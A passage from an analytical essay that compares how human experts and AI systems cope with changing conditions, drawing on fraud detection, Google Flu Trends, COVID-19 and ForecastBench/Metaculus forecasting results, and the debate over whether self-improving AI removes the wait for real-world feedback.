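Human experts' experience goes out of date too, so change puts AI at a disadvantage only if AI loses more accuracy than people do, takes longer to notice the change or takes longer to recover.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a new scam cuts an AI's accuracy from 95% to 80% for two weeks, and cuts investigators' accuracy from 85% to 80% for ten weeks. The AI loses three times as much accuracy at first, but its total loss is smaller (15 points for two weeks, against 5 points for ten), and it is never less accurate than the investigators. A bank choosing between them should give more weight to how accurate each one is throughout the scam than to how far its accuracy fell.

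### Why people might cope better

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. The formula is usually right, but today the man has a broken leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, while anyone who hears about this one knows that he will probably stay at home. People know a lot about the world beyond the task, so they can sometimes deal with a new fact the first time they see it.

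In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of thought about expert judgement, tried to work out when it deserves trust. They treat the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a sign of real expertise. Some doctors, for example, realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and start searching for the true diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for replacing human judgement with an algorithm, including that change is unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete.

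The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this the stable-world principle. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* (The Living Library), he adds that people rely solely on recent experience only when a situation is unstable. If he is right, people respond to changing conditions as the theory of drift recommends, by learning from a shorter period of recent experience.

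### People need regular conditions too

According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop skilled intuition only if the environment offers reliable cues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Neonatal intensive care nurses can detect some infections before blood tests do, because the early signs are similar from one baby to the next. Experienced firefighters can often tell that a house is about to collapse, but may have no useful intuition about a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been damaged in an unexpected way.

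By this standard, only some fraud work is good for building intuition. An investigator who phones a cardholder learns straight away whether an alarm was right, but one who approves a payment to an investment scam may not find out for years. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions in which experts did better with stable material than with changing material. Auditors had a mixed record, and may judge figures such as unpaid invoices much better than signs of fraud.

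Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. A bank that never checks whether the payments it blocks were fraudulent can be misled in a similar way, whether people or models do the blocking.

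Meehl's own evidence weakens the case for relying on people to spot exceptions such as the broken leg. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas used only part of the information the judges had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman and Klein cite a later review of 136 studies, in which formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. The human judges could act on any unusual fact they noticed but rarely did better, so either such facts were rare or the judges also saw exceptions where there were none.

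People are also inconsistent. In one experiment, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and a researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. But these comparisons average over all kinds of cases, so people could still have an advantage just after a sudden change.

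### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what percentage of visits to US doctors were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 search queries from 50 million candidates and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. The estimates closely followed official figures in 2007 and 2008 but missed the outbreak of swine flu in 2009. Google expanded the model to about 160 queries. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google updated it twice more and shut it down in 2015.

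Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, compared Flu Trends with a much simpler rule in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022). The rule predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends, based on revised official figures. With the figures available at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

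The rule recovered from surprises within about a week because it used only the latest report. Flu Trends had learned that flu comes in winter, so it underestimated swine flu in the summer of 2009. Its first two versions also became less accurate over time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that news reports led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity, and that the model may have counted these searches as signs of illness. Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* also points to changes in how people searched, though it describes the 2009 error as an overestimate.

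This is good evidence that an elaborate model can do worse than a simple rule when conditions change, but no human forecaster took part, and a computer can follow the rule as easily as a person can. The rule's simplicity may not have been its main advantage. A regression that the researchers refitted every week did about as well as the rule, and slightly better with the figures available at the time (an error of 0.24), whereas Google updated its model only three times in eight years. The rule also couldn't be applied until the official report came out on Friday, while Flu Trends gave an estimate from the start of the week.

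Other tests used rules that came from experienced people. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recount that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while a statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online CD shop, the rule and the model did equally well. The managers had learned a useful rule, but it was simple enough for anyone to write down and give to a machine.

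### Forecasting COVID-19

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts every week from October 2020 to March 2021. Thirty-two people, seventeen of whom described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology, predicted cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The researchers averaged each week's human forecasts and compared the result with a combination of about five models from other research groups.

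Forecasts received lower scores for smaller errors, with allowance for how much uncertainty each forecast expressed. Two weeks ahead, the human forecast scored 11% lower (better) than the combined models for cases, but 26% higher (worse) for deaths. People also did better on cases at the other horizons, although they were overconfident.

Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can learn. Case numbers can change direction when people change their behavior, and the recorded number also depends on who gets tested, which changed in Germany in November. The results therefore fit the idea that people do relatively well where relationships are unstable. But most participants made forecasts only once, a typical combined forecast came from six people, and the only two participants who took part every week had helped write the study.

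An earlier study that Bosse and colleagues cite suggests the opposite. People were better than models at forecasting US flu seasons, for which there were years of earlier data. They did slightly worse than models when chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, arrived in parts of the Americas where it had been largely unknown, so people had no experience of it to draw on either.

### Language models against expert forecasters

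Flu Trends could only count searches, whereas a language model can read a news report about a new virus and take it into account. Researchers now test these models on hundreds of questions about future events, such as company results and elections, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

The best human competitors are "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, which uses a version of the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

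In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, gets forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

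The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable.

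The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the best bots answer the same new questions in each tournament. It combines each team's forecasts and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

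| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The Pros' lead has almost disappeared, though the results are too noisy to rule out a small advantage for either side. In the spring, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The best individual Pros are still ahead, with four of the ten beating every bot in the summer.

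### Copying the market

An AI can look like a good forecaster by repeating what people already think. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows roughly how likely they think an event is. Good Judgment points out that when the institute showed GPT-4.5 these prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

*Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions as well as the market did, but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain that rates would be cut, while the AI at times put the chance below 90%. If AI systems depend on market prices, they could lose accuracy when a change is too new for human traders to have understood it.

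But superforecasters have trouble beating the market too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined results for ForecastBench's 527 forecasters up to August 2026 and found that none had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a company called Vaticinus, reports that superforecasters' predictions contained much more information not already in the price than LLMs' predictions did, but it had only one round of human forecasts.

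### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they don't expect huge amounts of computation to give AI the decisive advantage in forecasting that it has in chess. They think trained teams can already get close to the lowest error that the available data allow. Better data, such as more accurate polls, would lower that error.

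So far the results are consistent with the prediction, since AI has caught up with expert forecasters but not clearly overtaken them. The argument behind the prediction looks less secure, because computation may matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor expect if more research keeps making forecasts better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. A year earlier, De Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

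If the bots led the Pros on geopolitical questions by as much as the Pros led the bots in 2025, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. Metaculus also asks about business, science and sport, so a lead across all its questions might not show this. Even if the bots led on geopolitical questions, people who used AI might keep up with them, and Narayanan and Kapoor count mastery of such tools as part of human ability.

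Even a rough tie with the experts is informative about the effects of change, because the bots were forecasting events that happened after their training, while the experts had been following the news. However, new events don't always mean that the world works differently. Polls may predict this year's election as well as they predicted the last one, in which case lessons from past elections still apply. Also, no one arranges elections to fool forecasters, the way fraudsters arrange payments to fool a bank.

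Forecasts of AI progress are a harder test because past rates of progress have been a poor guide. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is usually good advice for people too, but it fails when change speeds up.

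AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how a new policy would affect crime. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and that experts think it is still behind top superforecasters. The Lucas critique concerns this kind of question, and fraud teams face it when they ask how criminals would respond to a new rule.

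### Noticing a change and spreading the lesson

An expert may recognise a new fraud trick from one or two cases, whereas an older fraud model has to be retrained on many examples. A current language model that takes its instructions from a prompt is closer to the expert in this respect.

Results from Metaculus's bots suggest that a fixed model can stay useful for quite a while if it receives current information. A bot that used OpenAI's o3 model came second in the tournament for April to June 2025. In spring 2026, a bot with the same model, current news and much the same instructions ranked fourth of the 65 that Metaculus had built. Other developers' bots had overtaken it by then, but it still ranked above bots that used several newer models in the same test.

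A bank also has to get each lesson to everyone who reviews payments. Suppose investigators notice a new trick after 5 days and take 5 more to confirm it and write guidance. The bank then trains the same number of reviewers each day and finishes after another 20 days. On average, half of the reviewers are untrained during those 20 days, so the bank loses as much protection as it would in 10 days with nobody trained. A bank that relies on labels to reveal the trick has to wait 30 days before it can start. The numbers in this table are invented.

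| Who finds and applies the lesson | Days to notice | Days to confirm | Days to spread | Equivalent days unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators only | 5 | 5 | 20, gradually | 20 |
| AI only, from late labels | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Investigators notice, older model retrained | 5 | 5 | 20, all at the end | 30 |
| Investigators notice, AI follows instructions | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

With these numbers, investigators recover faster than an older model that must be retrained, but an AI that can follow new instructions halves the loss if people spot the trick for it. An AI that could spot the trick itself within 5 days would do equally well without their help. A company can also copy a model and its instructions, which is a bigger advantage when the workforce is large. Five people in one office can share a lesson over lunch, while a platform with thousands of moderators in several countries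 may need weeks. Copying also helps when experienced people leave, because their replacements would have to learn old lessons again.

A quick correction can be wrong, and a mistaken instruction also reaches every copy of the AI at once. Testing the correction on a small share of cases first would reduce the risk but cause some delay.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose each of a bank's investigators has a 50% chance of recognising a new trick, independently of the others, and a gang's next ten payments go to ten different investigators. The chance that nobody notices is 1 in 1,024. If one model with the same 50% chance reviews all ten payments and treats them alike, it has a 50% chance of missing them all. On average, the investigators and the model each catch half of the payments. But the bank will almost certainly learn about the trick if it uses investigators, whereas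 if it uses the model, the gang can often repeat the trick until the earlier payments are labelled as fraud.

Shared errors also limit what a team of models gains by combining its answers. If *n* equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is this share of one forecaster's variance:

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

Averaging the forecasts of ten forecasters with independent errors cuts the error variance to 10% of a single forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it only to 82%, and no number of forecasters could bring it below 80%. Copies of one model that receive the same information make highly correlated errors, so adding more copies helps little.

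In the spring tournament, the best Metaculus bot scored −4.5 against the Pros alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, while a team of the top ten scored −0.3. Most of this decline probably came from adding weak forecasters, but some developers also try to reduce shared errors. One added Grok to a team of models partly because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

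Human experts' errors are also correlated. Investigators who attended the same training course may all overlook the same trick, and top forecasters were wrong together about AI progress. A company can try to make AI errors more varied by using different models or giving copies of one model different information. It can measure whether people's errors are more varied than the AI's by giving both the same cases.

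### Teams of people and AI

The COVID-19 results suggest that one way to combine people and models is to give each the forecasts it makes best. Another is to let AI decide most cases and have people step in when conditions seem unusual. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and investigators overrule it in 80 cases. If they are right in 50 of those and wrong in 30, the number of errors falls to 80. If they are right in only 20, it rises to 140. Overruling the model therefore helps only if people can distinguish facts that make its prediction wrong from facts that are merely striking.

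Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in an intuition is an unreliable guide to whether it is right, because a wrong intuition can feel just as convincing as a right one. Sometimes it is more skilful not to react to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market pricing shifted towards an end to US Federal Reserve interest rate rises. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company chose this single favourable case itself, but it shows how experience can help people ignore dramatic news.

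People also have to be paying attention when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein recommend that people keep monitoring both an algorithm's performance and changes in its environment, but note that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A more accurate model could make this worse, because reviewers would see fewer errors and get less practice at spotting them. After a few years of this, reviewers might be no better than the model at noticing a new scam.

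A bank could guard against this by having investigators judge a random sample of payments before they see the AI's scores. They would stay in practice, and the bank would learn whether they or the AI recognised each new tactic first. The flu, COVID-19 and forecasting comparisons can't show who would recognise new fraud tactics first, because nobody in them was trying to avoid detection. The moderation tests described earlier generally treat human labels as the right answers, so they can't show when a model recognises a new code that the human reviewers have missed.

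## Arguments over whether faster AI removes the limit

An AI that recognised new scams as quickly as the best investigators might still have to wait for the first victims to notice their money was gone. People who disagree about AI's speed limit mostly argue about how fast AI can learn something for the first time and say little about relearning, but we can use their arguments to ask whether much faster AI would remove the wait.

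### A four-premise argument

The case for a permanent limit in a changing environment could run as follows:

1. People keep changing their behaviour in response to AI systems.
2. Developers can't predict all of these changes.
3. They can learn about the unpredicted ones only from outcomes in the world, such as a customer reporting a theft.
4. Faster AI can't make those outcomes arrive much sooner.

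If all four are true, every deployed system will keep making some mistakes that its developers could have avoided only with information that wasn't yet available. This lag would be permanent, though the losses it causes could still shrink from year to year. For the average loss not to shrink toward zero, the total amount of unpredicted change would also have to keep growing in proportion to time.

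This argument is a reconstruction. Its claims about slow outcomes are adapted from Narayanan and Kapoor, and its claims about changing behaviour come from research on drift and strategic behaviour.

### Responses that stop paying

People may stop changing their behavior in response to AI. Drivers have no reason to keep surprising a navigation app, and some responses settle after a few rounds of retraining. Fraudsters do have a reason to keep changing, but only while new methods are profitable. Suppose a gang spends $50,000 developing a method that earns $5,000 a day until the bank blocks it. If the bank takes 30 days, the gang makes a profit of $100,000. If the bank takes less than ten days, the gang loses money. A defender that blocks new methods quickly enough could therefore remove the reason to develop them.

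However, AI also makes attacks cheaper. If the method cost only $5,000 to develop, the bank would have to block it within a day. The gang could also use it on other banks, or stop attacking bank systems and deceive customers instead, as some British criminals may have done when card fraud became harder.

In law, the contest can continue even when everyone follows the rules. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that lawyers can always do more research or add more terms to a contract. They see no natural limit to the extra work that could absorb AI's efficiency gains.

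An environment can also keep responding to AI without making what AI has learned false. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a proposal to measure AI's progress by the share of live problems it solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. Cotra objected that once AI can solve one type of problem, people will use it on all problems of that type, leaving only the ones it can't solve. AI's score could stay low for years while AI kept improving and its lessons stayed true.

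### Simulated opponents

Defenders don't have to wait for attackers to reveal a new method if they can find it first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzing tools. These tools feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail.

This works well for software because defenders can test an exact copy of the program that attackers will face. An input that crashes the copy will probably crash the original too. The US defence research agency DARPA went further by having automated systems attack and defend against each other in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in 2016. Narayanan told Cotra that this was much more realistic than most cybersecurity tests because each system had to do the whole job of protecting a complex target and respond in seconds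 instead of days.

A language model could think of thousands of scams in an afternoon, but a bank would still have to work out which ones would fool real customers. Simulated customers would not be exact copies of real ones, and if they fell for different scams, the bank would prepare for the wrong attacks. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a similar problem in AI research. They thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad was harder.

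The Nairobi phone experiment partly tested the idea of simulated opponents, because the researchers predicted how people would game a rule before anyone had faced it. The predictions helped them design a more robust rule, but missed the trick of leaving a phone line open all day, which an AI might have thought of. The predictions also depended on months of experiments with real people, and would go out of date if gaming became easier. Developers who replace deployment with a simulation still have to keep updating the simulation.

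Better AI might foresee more than human experts can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that errors that look unavoidable may only reflect human limits. Its example is protein structure prediction, where people were stuck at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But a fraudster, unlike a protein, can react to being predicted by guessing what the bank expects and doing something else.

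Even so, surprise alone doesn't help fraudsters much. If they choose at random among ten tricks, no AI can reliably predict which will come next, but the bank can prepare for all ten. It needs real-world outcomes only for tricks that aren't on its list, and AI could make the list much longer.

Narayanan said the most convincing evidence against the speed limit would be a real-world skill that developers had built purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving or planning a wedding. A changing environment would require a stricter test. Developers could train one fraud detector against simulated criminals and another on real payments, stop updating both, and see which caught more fraud six months later. They could also compare the detector trained in simulation with one that kept learning from real payments. If the detector trained in simulation did just as well, developers would not need real-world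 outcomes, at least over that period.

### Models that need fewer examples

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans, doubts that learning from the world has to be slow. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The group suggests that self-driving cars took much longer because AI learns less from each example, and sees no reason why this should remain true. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more efficient learner might learn a great deal from them.

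Cotra thinks AI companies hope that practice in areas where data are plentiful will reduce the amount of data they need elsewhere. For example, after ten million rounds of various video games, a model might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to learn a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that language models can already learn from very few examples, but only on a limited set of tasks. They add that there may be no single method that makes learning efficient everywhere.

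A model that learns from fewer examples still has to wait for those examples to be labeled. Suppose a new scam produces 100 fraudulent payments a day, and the bank learns about each one 30 days later. A model that needs 1,000 examples has to wait about 40 days, and a model that needs only one has to wait 30. If the scam happens just once a day, the waits are about 1,030 days and 30 days. More efficient learning would therefore shorten the wait enormously for rare scams, but much less for common scams with late labels.

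AI also can't simply teach itself what has changed. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey on AI that improves itself, models that train on their own output without an outside signal get worse. That signal can come from outside deployment, such as from a program that checks proofs. But no such program can determine whether a payment that looks normal to a bank was part of a scam.

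It's hard to measure how well AI learns during use, because researchers have to be sure that a model didn't already know what it seems to learn. Cotra and Narayanan discussed a test in which a model had to learn a language that wasn't in its training data from a phrasebook. Cotra found the result unsatisfying because the test didn't require fluency. The forecasting bot that still did well in 2026 combined a 2025 model with current news, so it used new facts without permanently learning them. Access to current news is enough if somebody has already reported a new trick, but not if the model has to discover it.

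Self-improving AI might solve other problems before this one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it plausible that AI research agents will make progress that benchmarks can measure but be less effective at the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. It also notes that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better training environments, which AI could help design.

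### Getting outcomes sooner

Some outcomes already arrive at machine speed, such as whether a program crashes or how prices change in the markets where a fund trades. More may do so as machines deal with each other more often.

When companies depend on people to report outcomes, they can get the first report sooner by sharing data. Suppose each victim of a new scam has the same chance of noticing it on any given day, and notices after 30 days on average. If a bank has five victims on the first day, the first report arrives after about six days on average. If ten banks share reports and have 50 victims in total, it arrives after about 14 hours. Sharing would help most if a model could learn from a single report. However, one report might not reveal how the scam works, and privacy rules may prevent the banks from sharing the details.

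The calculation also assumes that victims notice the fraud independently, but a skilled scammer prevents this. In an investment scam, the criminals may show every victim fake profits and then disappear with the money, so all the victims find out at about the same time. A bank could use AI to phone customers about suspicious payments, but a customer who trusts the scammer will say the payment is fine.

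Other outcomes include a waiting period by definition, such as whether a defendant goes two years without re-arrest. Developers can instead use an earlier sign, such as re-arrest within three months, but they must then assume that it still predicts the later outcome, and that relationship can also change.

Some delays come from rules and institutions, which people can change. Kapoor and colleagues argue that finding a bottleneck should be only the start of an analysis. Clinical trials slow down new medicines, for example, so the researchers ask how to make drug testing faster, including what prevents more testing by computer simulation. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to overcome some bottlenecks itself, such as by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Neither approach would shorten the time a victim takes to notice a convincing scam.

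### AI on both sides

When attackers and defenders both use AI, the result depends on how much it shortens each side's reply time. Suppose attackers start looking for a new method as soon as the bank blocks the old one. If they need *A* days to find one, and the bank then needs *R* days to block it, the bank is exposed for this share of the time:

*R*/(*R* + *A*)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the bank at first needs 30 days. It spends 20 of them waiting for victims' reports and 10 on work that AI can speed up. Attackers need 60 days.

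| | Attackers' reply time | Bank's reply time | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 30 days | 33% |
| Everything ten times faster | 6 days | 3 days | 33% |
| Work ten times faster, but reports still take 20 days | 6 days | 21 days | 78% |
| The same, but 20 of the attackers' 60 days were also waiting | 24 days | 21 days | 47% |
| Reports take 20 days, but the bank has already blocked 80% of new methods | 30 days | 21 days | 41% |

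If both reply times shrink by the same factor, the bank is still exposed for a third of the time, but it has to respond to about 41 new methods a year instead of four. If AI speeds up only the work and not the waiting, it favours the side that spends less of its reply time waiting. Attackers often get feedback faster, because they can see straight away whether a payment went through. But they may also have to wait, for example while they recruit people to receive the stolen money.

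In the last row, the bank has used simulated attacks to block four fifths of new methods in advance. Attackers then have to develop five methods on average to find one that works, which takes them 30 days. Blocking methods in advance can therefore make up for much of the bank's disadvantage, even if victims' reports don't arrive any sooner. The loss depends on more than the share of time exposed. Faster attackers might steal more per day, while a limit on transfers would reduce the loss without shortening anyone's reply time.

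Some people argue that attackers have a built-in advantage because they need only one weak point, while defenders have to protect them all. Narayanan considers this too simple because defenders can also automate the search for weak points and use several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't let an attacker in. Cotra worries that harmful uses of AI will spread faster than helpful ones because regulation doesn't hold back the harmful ones. For example, a bank may have to spend months validating a new model that a gang can use on the day it comes out.

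Defenders can sometimes slow the contest down instead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with measures such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves. A bank could hold unusual payments for a day, though this would also delay honest customers.

Curl and colleagues argue that the outcome of a lawsuit often depends on how good each side's lawyers are compared with the other's, so if AI helps both sides equally, each has to do more work for the same result. They compare this with the spread of digital documents. Better search tools could have made it cheaper to exchange evidence before trial, but lawyers also had far more documents to demand from each other. In a survey of large American companies, average litigation costs rose from $66 million per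 company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of this increase was due to digital documents. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes similar arms races in scientific research.

Keeping up in arms races like these is expensive. But a lawyer's knowledge of contract law can stay correct throughout, much as a trading signal can stay accurate after everyone learns it.

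### Self-improving AI and the normal-technology debate

The wider debate is largely about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that most claims about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

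The claim that faster AI does not remove the limit is most convincing about time spent waiting for feedback. Redesigning a fraud detector will not make victims check their bank statements sooner. The claim is less convincing about the number of examples AI needs, because how much a system learns from each example depends on its design, which self-improving AI might improve.

Researchers don't agree on what would hold self-improvement back. In *AI Researchers' Views*, computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One participant said data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that basic constraints will limit progress however much research AI does. It also describes the reply that very capable systems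 could find ways round those constraints. The report distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast the economy changes, so laboratories could make rapid progress that outsiders hardly notice.

Almost everyone in this debate is discussing speed in general. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI, but this doesn't settle how long lessons from deploying AI stay useful. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, finds that the essay rests mainly on the prediction that there is no fast path to extremely general AI, and on the choice to keep people in charge. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, which would be true even if nobody tried to defeat a system.

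Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. This gap matters for changing environments because detecting a new investment scam, for example, is like an open-ended task in that nobody can quickly check whether the AI was right.

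Curl and colleagues, and Cotra and Narayanan in their exchange about attackers and defenders, come closest to discussing environments that respond. They focus on who gains the advantage and don't estimate how quickly old lessons stop being useful.

The two main camps agree that the rapid arrival of "strong AGI" would count against the normal-technology view. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and handle new situations at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. They accept that if developers built and deployed it within a decade, their normal-technology framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

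Such an AI might start work at a bank knowing every trick on record and able to think of many more. It would still have to find out when criminals started using any trick it hadn't already blocked.
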